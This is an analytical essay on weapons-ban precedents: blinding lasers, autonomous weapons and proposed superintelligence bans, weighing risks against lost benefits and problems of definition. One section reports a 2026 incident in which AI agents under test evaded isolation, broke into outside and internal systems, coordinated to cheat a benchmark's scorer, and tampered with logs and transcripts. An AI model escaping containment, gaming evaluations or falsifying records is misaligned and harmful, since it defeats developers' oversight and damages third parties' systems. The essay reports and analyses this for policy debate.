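- Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to seeing at 20 feet less than a normally sighted person can see at 200.

The agreement did not ban production. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. An Austrian proposal that states should consult each other about compliance also lapsed for lack of time. Weeks later, a US Army lawyer argued that the protocol prohibited only the mass blinding of soldiers and allowed the blinding of individuals. Perry rejected this interpretation in May 1996.

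The protocol banning blinding lasers came into force on 30 July 1998. In a press release included in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called blinding lasers the first weapon since exploding bullets in 1868 that states had outlawed before it was deployed on the battlefield. No state has used them in armed conflict.

It is hard to know how much harm the protocol prevented. The ICRC predicted that the lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, but the American version cost between $85,000 and $100,000. Mass production might have lowered the price, but nobody found out. Any successful ban of this kind has the same problem, because it prevents the events that would show whether the forecast was right. The cancelled American order is the best evidence that the campaign made a difference.

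Little would also have been lost if the ban on blinding lasers had proved unnecessary. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, and Human Rights Watch notes that doctors went on to use lasers routinely in eye surgery. Under the unequal weighing described earlier, even a modest chance of widespread blinding could justify giving up so little.

Some lawyers still think the ban on blinding lasers was a mistake. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post in Just Security, argues that it is odd to let a state burn enemy soldiers to death with a laser but not blind them. The ICRC justified the ban partly on the grounds that blindness could not be cured and that no device could replace sight. Another Just Security post by the same author replies that advances in treating blindness are undermining this claim, and that a law against a particular technology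 can soon rest on outdated science. A state that bans a technology early may therefore be wrong about future treatments as well as about the harm.

### Is it a good precedent?

In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), legal consultant Natalie Nunn still recommends the protocol as a model. She argues that states succeeded because they acted early, set a limit that engineers could understand and left legitimate uses alone. She would prohibit autonomous weapons that select and attack human targets without meaningful human control, and regulate the others.

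In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Rebecca Crootof (2015) agrees that the protocol worked, but thinks it worked for reasons that do not apply to autonomous weapons. She combined her own historical study with one by Sean Watts and listed twelve factors that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Only one of them, public concern and activism, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The others were irrelevant or inconclusive, or suggested that the weapons would be hard to regulate. The table gives her judgments on six of the factors, and the last column applies the same questions to AI.

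| Factor | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons, 2015 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Replaceable, for example by lasers that dazzle temporarily | Uniquely effective where people cannot survive or react in time | Frontier AI is very useful; superintelligence could be far more so |
| Known effects | Well understood and limited | New, with no weapon capable of similar independent action | Partly understood for frontier AI, unknown for superintelligence |
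| Already in service | Not used in combat | In development and in use | Frontier AI is in wide use; superintelligence does not exist |
| Unnecessary suffering | Likely, given the alternatives | Not inherent in the weapon | No clear equivalent |
| Scope of the ban | Clear and narrow | Unclear | Disputed |
| Public campaign | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Human Rights Watch had anticipated the objection that autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers. It accepted that autonomous weapons might transform warfare and that blinding lasers would not have, but concluded that this made a ban more pressing. Crootof answered that it had not considered how the same difference would affect states' willingness to give the weapons up. Both points can be true, since a weapon's potential to revolutionise war may make a ban more important and also harder to achieve. Crootof's factors help predict whether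 states will agree to a ban, but they don't determine whether one is justified.

Human Rights Watch (2016) still insisted that only an absolute ban, adopted before the weapons entered arsenals, could address all its concerns. Crootof preferred a new framework convention with separate protocols on issues such as accountability and proliferation, because states may regulate weapons they will not prohibit, as they have with nuclear weapons.

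Advanced AI resembles autonomous weapons more than lasers on most of these factors. The main difference is that superintelligence does not exist, so no army or company would have to surrender it. This strengthens the case for the 2025 statement more than the case for halting frontier AI. But governments in 1995 knew what they were giving up, and they cannot know this about superintelligence. Its supporters expect it to cure diseases, while its opponents expect it to end human control, and the laser negotiations offer no guidance on weighing such large hopes and fears. The ICRC could bring doctors to Vienna to explain an injury they had studied. AI campaigners have had to rely mainly on arguments about systems nobody has built, although since July 2026 they have also had some evidence from existing ones.

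### What AI agents did in July 2026

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shortly before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. It happened while OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks with reduced safeguards. The models were running as agents, meaning they could take actions on computers without a person directing each step, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they got around the controls. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

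*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack that AI agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. The three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

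According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own test environment, used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any task in the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. The Italian site noze reports in *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

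Explanations of the models' behavior changed as evidence came in. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The outside investigators concluded that the models were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Neither explanation involves malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

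The investigation had limits. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' own records are not fully reliable. The investigators studied events from 26 June, but OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed a failure of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, as much as a failure of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and that its agents had reached other outside systems.

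The incident is most relevant to two of the 2024 red lines. Agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had asked for, though it is less clear that the attack was "seriously damaging" in the sense the scientists meant. The agents also tried to deceive the scorer and alter logs, which is relevant to the fear that AI systems will mislead the people who test them.

The attack is also limited evidence about loss of control. For several days the agents acted together outside the restrictions their developer had set. They needed no hostile intentions, since pursuing a good score was enough, and many researchers have expected the problem to arise this way. But people stopped them, so the attack does not show that a system could permanently escape correction. The case for weighing the two mistakes so unequally depends mostly on that harm.

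In this case, the agents did not cause several other predicted harms, such as improving themselves or helping someone make a biological weapon. Because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, the incident is also weak evidence about how released products behave. It provides almost no evidence about autonomous weapons, which have their own battlefield record.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on her blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. A sceptic of a ban could argue that people can learn from failures without one, since the damage was limited and outsiders were investigating within weeks, but the missed warnings weaken that argument. They are clearer evidence for closer supervision of testing than for a prohibition on superintelligence, because a company could have acted on them in May without stopping its research.

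A better test of the larger forecast would be whether such behaviour grows as models become more capable, or disappears when developers change their training methods. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for the access needed to investigate this. Independent researchers would have to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough studies would remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed.

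## What is lost if the feared technology would have done good?

Armies lost very little by giving up blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons and advanced AI might save many lives, so people could lose far more from an unnecessary ban on either.

### Arkin's case for lawful machines

The best-known argument that autonomous weapons could protect civilians is that they could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, even if imperfectly. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army helped to fund, made this argument in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013). He wrote that soldiers have gone on committing atrocities despite some 150 years of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. The causes he listed include revenge after heavy losses, poor training, weak leadership and the pleasure of having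 power to kill. He thought that many soldiers could not keep strictly to the law under the conditions of modern combat.

He gave several reasons why it might be:

- It doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure whether someone is a civilian. A soldier who waits may die.
- Its designers can leave out fear and anger.
- It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.
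- It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already expect. Arkin's example was the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It can record what the soldiers beside it do, which might deter them from committing crimes.

Arkin claimed little for existing technology. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily". He also limited his claim to narrow missions in which a machine would meet few kinds of situations. In *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a debate in which he took the opposing side, Arkin (2015) gave clearing rooms and countering snipers as examples. He wanted armies to use the weapons alongside soldiers rather than in place of them, and in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency.

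He therefore preferred a moratorium to a ban, and supported the one Heyns proposed in 2013. A moratorium would keep the weapons out of service while researchers studied whether they could protect civilians better than soldiers do, whereas a ban might end the research. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch had described the use of precision-guided bombs in cities as a moral imperative. He thought the same reasoning might oblige armies to use robots if they proved even more precise. He said he would accept a ban if the research failed.

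He favored a moratorium, but in 2013 he also wrote that "the horse is out of the barn" and that a ban looked unenforceable, and a moratorium would need enforcing too. The law professor Kenneth Anderson argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a moratorium would share many of a ban's problems. In his view, states would struggle to distinguish autonomous weapons from highly automated ones, those with the least invested would join first, and the states whose conduct was most worrying would defect.

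Campaigners reply that Arkin leaves out other consequences of these weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat’s Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) accepts that better weapons may comply better with the law, but only after what could be a long period of unlawful attacks. It adds that a weapon that can reliably tell people apart is also a better tool for genocide and targeted killing, which is a danger from armies that, unlike the one in Arkin's argument, don't want to obey the law. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, another supporter of a ban feared that networked weapons would spread beyond one territory or war, and that their unintended effects might outweigh any benefit.

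In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach concedes that saving the lives of one's own soldiers is an obvious moral good, though he shares Asaro's worry that doing so makes wars easier to start. He would ban the weapons but allow exceptions, such as missile defences and probably machines that protect refugees. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to show that the weapon was controllable and that someone would answer for it. In practice this is close to Arkin's moratorium, since both men would make the weapon's supporters prove their case. But if nobody ever did so conclusively, Wallach's ban would remain, while states would come under pressure to end a moratorium.

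### Soldiers' lives against nuclear war

Aguirre's 2020 post included a calculation of whether the weapons would save lives overall. He imagined a war in which N soldiers would die. If autonomous weapons replaced them, all N would survive, but the probability that this war or a related one turned nuclear and killed M people would rise from p₁ to p₂. The expected deaths are:

- with human soldiers, N + p₁M
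- with autonomous weapons, p₂M

Aguirre gave the difference as (p₂ − p₁)(M − N), but subtracting the first line from the second gives (p₂ − p₁)M − N. His version implies that any rise in the probability of nuclear war makes the weapons worse as long as M is larger than N. With the correct formula, they cause more deaths than they prevent only if the rise is greater than N/M.

His conclusion still holds because N/M is tiny. He estimated N at tens of thousands at most and M at 1 to 7 billion. If N is 50,000, the break-even rise is 0.005 percentage points for a war that kills 1 billion people and 0.0007 points for one that kills 7 billion.

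Bogosian's figures are more favorable to the weapons. At the time, wars involving states killed about 87,000 people a year. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save 21,750 lives a year, or about 650,000 over thirty years. The weapons would then do net harm if they raised the chance of a nuclear war over those thirty years by more than 0.065 percentage points (about 1 in 1,500), assuming such a war would kill 1 billion people. If it would kill 7 billion, the threshold would be 0.009 points (about 1 in 11,000). Doubling the number of lives saved would double both thresholds.

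Aguirre's example was a 10% relative increase in the probability of nuclear war, which he put somewhere between 0.5% and 20% over the next few decades. At the low end of his ranges for both the probability and the death toll, this means 500,000 expected deaths. That is fewer than the 650,000 lives Bogosian estimated the weapons would save, so the weapons would come out slightly ahead. With middling figures, a 10% chance of a war that kills 4 billion, the increase means 40 million expected deaths. Bogosian accepted that an increase of this size would outweigh the soldiers' lives, but he thought 10% too pessimistic. With the middling figures, expected deaths would exceed the lives saved even if the weapons raised the chance of nuclear war only from 10% to 10.02%.

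Nobody can measure a change that small, or even be sure of its direction. Bogosian argued that military incidents should escalate less often if fewer people die at the start. If he is right, the weapons would save lives in both ways. The Future of Life Institute cites war games by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. That is evidence for Aguirre's side, though players in a game don't face a real war. Because M is so large, a slight leaning either way decides whether to oppose the weapons. Someone who thinks it 51% likely that they raise the risk by one percentage point, and 49% likely that they lower it by as much, expects a net rise of 0.02 points, which is enough to oppose them on the middling figures.

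Wallach writes that for states that have accepted the laws of war, a violation of those laws must outweigh any calculation of benefits.

### Medicine and growth

Advanced AI could save far more lives than autonomous weapons could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People also die when medical research is delayed, though usually nobody can identify them.

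On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but wrote that stopping or pausing development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he thinks even a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen their safeguards.

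Amodei asserts his reasons more than he argues for them. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about Amodei's account of benefits and risks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also runs a company that would lose a great deal from a stop. Judging his claim requires quantifying the benefits and the risks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If there is a probability x that it kills everyone at once, launching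 it gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%.

The 97% limit is so high mainly because of the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses in later versions, the limit drops to about 44% in the simple choice between launching now and never launching.

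Bostrom's later models allow for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. They also account for people valuing extra years less when they already expect many. For example, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Even so, most of his results favour launching at once or after a delay of months or a few years. He finds longer delays better when the starting risk is very high and safety research makes slow progress.

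Economic growth justifies much less risk than longer lives do. Bostrom summarises a 2024 study by the economist Charles Jones, who asked how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who are already rich. If it loses value quickly, becoming ten times richer doesn't make up for much risk of dying. Extra years of life hold their value better, and Jones found that society could tolerate much more risk if AI also reduced mortality. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper, which Bostrom also cites, that faster growth might improve humanity's chances of survival, because a richer society spends more on safety and gets through its most dangerous period sooner.

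### The price of a one-year delay

The weapons formula also works for a delay to advanced AI. Let D be the number of deaths that advanced AI would prevent each year, and P the number of people alive, about 8 billion. A one-year delay leads to D additional deaths. If it reduces the chance of human extinction by r, it saves rP lives on average. The lives lost and saved are equal when r = D/P.

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. The table shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce extinction risk to be justified under different assumptions.

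| Share of today's deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost in a one-year delay | Break-even cut in risk, counting people alive now | Break-even cut, counting 100 billion future people as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.78 percentage points | 0.06 points |
| Half | 31 million | 0.39 points | 0.03 points |
| A tenth | 6.2 million | 0.08 points | 0.006 points |

The last column depends on a philosophical choice about how many future people to count. A hundred billion people is less than 800 years of births at today's rate of roughly 130 million a year, so someone who counts future generations could reasonably use a much larger number. Almost any reduction in extinction risk would then justify a delay. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately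 considers only people who already exist, and he says in a note on the forum version that a full answer would have to take other important factors into account.

Counting future generations changes the calculation less for weapons, because even a nuclear war that killed 7 billion people would leave survivors who could have descendants.

Whether a year's delay can cut the risk by as much as 0.78 percentage points depends mainly on the initial risk. Suppose a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 20%, the cut is 2 points, and the delay is worth it even if AI would prevent every death. If the risk is 2%, the cut is 0.2 points, and the delay is worth it only if AI would prevent fewer than about 16 million deaths a year. People can therefore agree on the arithmetic and disagree about a pause only because they differ on how dangerous AI is.

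Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short wait. To match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, he gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, one in forty or 2.5%. But only 62 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, less than 0.8%, because most people alive today will die decades from now. If the risk is again 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting stops raising average life expectancy after little more than half a year at a 2.5% death rate, but after about a decade at today's actual rate.

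### Does waiting reduce the risk?

All these calculations depend on a delay making AI safer, but it might not. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a more necessary one later. A delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to other dangers that superintelligence might have reduced. The r in the formula would then be close to zero or negative, and no number of future people could make the delay worthwhile.

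Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the real system, so in many of his scenarios developers should build it quickly and then wait, often for months or a few years, before deploying it. This assumes that researchers can study a system safely before its release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. If a superintelligence escaped in the same way, delaying its release could make no difference. A ban on building such a system would avoid this danger, but researchers would lose the knowledge they could gain only by studying it.

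Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog, knowing that the Grand Canyon is somewhere near. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough, he says, and the driver has to stop. He first used this analogy against Amodei's call to slow down and repeated it in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

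In Bostrom's analogy, a patient may die while waiting for an operation, whereas Häggström's driver is perfectly safe after stopping in fog. Bostrom is right that stopping does harm, which could mean losing as many as 62 million lives a year. But waiting is easier to justify if it is likely to make going ahead safer, as it would if safety research made steady progress.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

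A total of lives saved and lost also doesn't show whose lives they are. An army that replaces its soldiers with machines saves its own people, while a nuclear war would kill many people in countries that had no part in the decision. The civilians Arkin wanted to protect live where the fighting happens, often in a country that does not own the robots.

Everyone shares the risk of extinction from advanced AI, but some people have more to gain from taking it. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should usually want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many ethical theories do, therefore strengthens his case for speed. This holds only if benefits such as new medicine reach them, and Bostrom leaves most questions about how the benefits would be shared to others.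 People also don't always want what he says is in their interest. Häggström is 58, so he has more to gain from an early launch than most people, but he still wants development to stop.

One view of a good life favours a longer delay. If about seventy years makes a life complete, the old have already had theirs and the young have the most to lose from a reckless launch. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people see little value in great age mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

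Life expectancy is an average, so it can rise even when the most likely result is that everyone dies. In Bostrom's simplest model, building advanced AI raises it even at just under a 97% risk of extinction. People might reasonably object to that gamble, especially if a company takes it for them.

### Could narrower technology do most of the good?

A ban takes away only the benefits that permitted technology cannot provide. Most of the advantages Arkin lists don't require a machine to decide whom to kill. Better sensors, faster analysis and a record of crimes would help human soldiers too, and Arkin himself suggested systems that advise soldiers on ethics. A remotely controlled robot, like an autonomous one, has no life to protect, though Arkin notes that drone crews have also killed civilians. The clear loss would be decisions made without human emotion, or too fast for a person to make.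 Wallach's exception for missile defences would restore some of the speed.

In the AI case, the loss from waiting depends on how much medicine needs superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI, or medical research without AI, might produce major treatments first, though he expects clinical trials to slow them down. If such treatments came first, far fewer people would die because of a delay. He imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to about as many deaths as a delay of just under ten years would now, because people would die at the present rate for five years and at a tenth of it for the other 45.

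The same reasoning changes the table. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, but permitted systems could deliver four-fifths of that benefit, a ban would result in about 6 million extra deaths a year instead of 31 million. The break-even cut in risk would fall from 0.39 to 0.08 percentage points. But no one yet knows whether treatments for ageing will need superintelligence, and if they do, a ban would prevent nearly all the benefit that Bostrom hopes for.

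This gives supporters of a ban a strong reason to keep it narrow. According to Common Dreams (2026), the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The pause could lead to more deaths in its first years than the permanent ban would, because it might also hold back the less powerful systems that would be the most likely source of new medicines in the meantime.

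## What exactly would be banned, and when would the ban end?

A narrow ban needs a definition that separates the dangerous systems from the useful ones. Diplomats have been trying to write one for autonomous weapons since 2014. In early 2025 they had still not all agreed on one, according to *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kmentt, 2025). Alexander Kmentt heads the disarmament department of the Austrian foreign ministry and supports a treaty.

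### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and called anything simpler "automated". Wendell Wallach, who testified at the CCW in April 2016, took this to require nearly human abilities. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he contrasts the British definition with the one the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots favoured, under which a machine is autonomous if it can perform a task without immediate human intervention.

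Britain counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if it could understand a commander's intentions. Nobody knew how to build such a machine, so Britain could promise never to build one without giving up anything. A House of Lords committee on AI complained in 2018 that this definition was out of step with those of most other governments. China took a similar position that year, telling the CCW that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but listing five features of such weapons, one of which was that nobody could stop them once they had started. That ban would do little to restrict an army that fitted its weapons with an off switch.

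The American definition, in a 2012 Pentagon directive, is close to the campaign's. But the Pentagon uses it to decide which weapons its senior officials must review, so a broad definition doesn't oblige the United States to give up anything.

The table applies three definitions to four machines. The last column uses the scope from Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), which recommends that a treaty cover weapons that select and engage targets by processing sensor data.

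| Machine | British doctrine | The campaign's definition in 2016 | Human Rights Watch, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walking robot loaded with explosives and sent to map coordinates | Automated | Autonomous | Not covered, because a person chose the target |
| A cruise missile fired at a fixed building | Automated | Arguably autonomous | Not covered |
| A missile defence system that fires by itself | Automated | Autonomous | Covered, but not necessarily banned |
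| A machine that interprets orders as an officer would and finds its own targets | Autonomous | Autonomous | Covered, and probably banned |

Wallach imagines a walking robot sent to blow up a military outpost, which becomes a makeshift hospital while the robot is on its way. Most people would want someone to check the target before the robot explodes. But officers can do little about a cruise missile after launch either, so a rule strict enough to ban the robot could also ban weapons that armies have had for decades.

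The phrase "meaningful human control" was meant to avoid this problem by focusing on what people do. By the end of 2016 nearly all the states at the CCW had adopted it. Some thought it was enough for an officer to give a kill order before deploying the weapon, but others wanted a person to approve each attack as it happened. The first reading would let the robot destroy the hospital, and the second would rule out any missile defence that has to react faster than a person can. Human Rights Watch later divided control into decision-making, technological and operational components, but Kmentt reports that governments still disagree about how predictable a weapon must be and how well its operator must understand it.

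Wallach says the difficulty arises because lethal autonomy is a set of features that engineers can add to almost any weapon. A blinding laser, by contrast, is a particular device, and its use is fairly easy to prove afterwards. The difference between a lethal robot and a harmless one may be a few lines of code, which an army could remove before an inspection and restore later.

He therefore suggested that states begin with the moral principle that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans, and work through the ambiguous cases afterwards. Human Rights Watch similarly proposes a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Because the duty concerns what armies and police do, lawyers could apply it to weapons that nobody has thought of yet. But governments can all sign a principle and mean different things by it.

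### From a ban to two tiers

Anderson and Matthew Waxman, another American law professor, argued for regulation from the start. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) and *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they predicted that autonomy would arrive in small steps. For example, engineers might first let a remotely piloted aircraft dodge missiles by itself and then let it return fire because no pilot could react in time. They argued that a treaty would have to forbid one of these steps, and any choice would look arbitrary. A ban might also deprive armies of weapons that would spare civilians.

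They wanted the United States to write its own standards early, explain them openly and persuade its allies to adopt them, so that the rules could develop along with the weapons. The law of war already requires states to review new weapons, and those reviews could handle much of the regulation. The main advantage of their proposal over a treaty is that it needs no agreed definition of a banned weapon. But it relies on armies to restrain themselves, and China and Russia have no obvious reason to accept standards written in Washington.

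The campaign moved part of the way towards them. Human Rights Watch still insisted on an absolute ban in 2016, but in November 2019 the campaign published a list of treaty elements that combined prohibitions with rules. The treaty would ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, such as complex systems whose machine learning makes their effects unpredictable. It would also ban weapons that identify human targets from data such as weight, heat or sound, which Human Rights Watch considers an offence against human dignity. Armies could keep other weapons that select targets from sensor data, as long as people kept meaningful control over their use.

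Governments have been discussing a weaker version in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017. Under this two-tier approach, states would prohibit weapons that armies cannot use in accordance with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest, for instance by limiting where and for how long a weapon may operate. Kmentt writes that support for the approach is growing, though a small group of states would prefer to set no limits.

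Some of the second tier's rules would apply to weapons that a ban would never have covered. The second tier also makes the definition of a banned weapon less important. Under a simple ban, a weapon just outside the definition faces no new restriction, so governments have a strong reason to fight over the wording. With two tiers, that weapon would still have to meet the second tier's rules.

The campaign also gave something up in the compromise. Human Rights Watch argues that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and create a stigma that influences even states outside a treaty. A rule about how to use a weapon is unlikely to create as much stigma. The first tier of the governments' version also covers only weapons that nobody could use lawfully anyway, so a sceptic might ask what it adds. Kmentt answers that clear rules help commanders and arms companies know what the law requires. He concedes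 that the group's November 2024 draft does not deal effectively with weapons aimed at people, so the governments' version mostly leaves out the argument from dignity. The compromise has not yet produced a treaty.

### What counts as superintelligence?

The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* counts a system as superintelligent only if it significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A company could build a system that beat every human at nine tasks out of ten and argue that it had not built superintelligence, just as Britain could argue that its weapons were merely automated. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* left the definitions to governments. That made the text easier to sign, but negotiators would face the same kind of argument over definitions that has occupied the CCW.

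Sanders and Casar need more precise wording, because people who broke their law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In September 2026 the two sponsors published three different descriptions of the systems they would ban:

- A summary that Sanders and Casar released as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.
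- A press release of the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covers AI that surpasses human intelligence, along with systems that have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.
- Their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

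All three also cover systems capable of overthrowing the government, whatever their other abilities.

Current chatbots already equal most people at translation, arithmetic, recalling facts and many kinds of programming. If those tasks amount to "a broad range", the first wording might have made existing products illegal. The later wording sets a higher bar, but it doesn't specify whether a system must outperform an average person or the best expert in each domain, so courts could reach very different results.

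The bill would also ban abilities that the sponsors regard as early signs of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement. Unlike the earlier proposals, the bill covers possession, since a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from existing systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

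### Capability, compute or conduct

A definition based on capability is the most direct, because people fear what these systems could do. However, developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a ban on developing superintelligence has to apply before then, so regulators would have to predict what a training run will produce. A general standard of human-level ability would also miss a model that was brilliant at designing viruses and mediocre at everything else. Sanders and Casar's list of early signs would catch that model, but it has other problems.

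Compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is easier to measure in advance, and inspectors can at least look for the chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A separate US Senate bill, S. 2938, would set the threshold for an "advanced" system at 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary gives no figure for their pause, so it isn't clear which systems would count as advanced.

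Thresholds of this kind can ban weaker models and allow stronger ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴. A limit of 10²⁵ would have stopped GPT-4 and allowed DeepSeek-V3, which is more capable. An enormous model trained only on weather records would also exceed the limit, even though it couldn't plan anything. The 2023 pause letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" is similarly ambiguous, since DeepSeek-V3 is more powerful in ability but not in compute.

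Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that a limit on compute would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models of the same size. A limit on training also would not limit how many copies of a model a company may run, and more than a thousand OpenAI agents communicated with one another during the Hugging Face incident.

The third option is to ban conduct, as most of the 2024 red lines do in part. No one has to define intelligence to forbid an AI system from breaking into other people's computers. But such a rule takes effect only when a system misbehaves, in a test or in the world, so it would miss a system that behaved well until its release. The ban is preemptive only if tests reliably provoke the forbidden behaviour. The July agents tried to alter logs, which shows how hard that could be.

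Lists of forbidden abilities can also catch harmless software. Pluribus, which beat professional poker players in 2019, can deceive humans because it bluffs. A spam filter that learns from users' complaints changes how it works. Lawmakers could exempt games and filters, but each exemption would give companies another boundary to argue about. Wallach had the same difficulty with missile defences and machines that might protect refugees.

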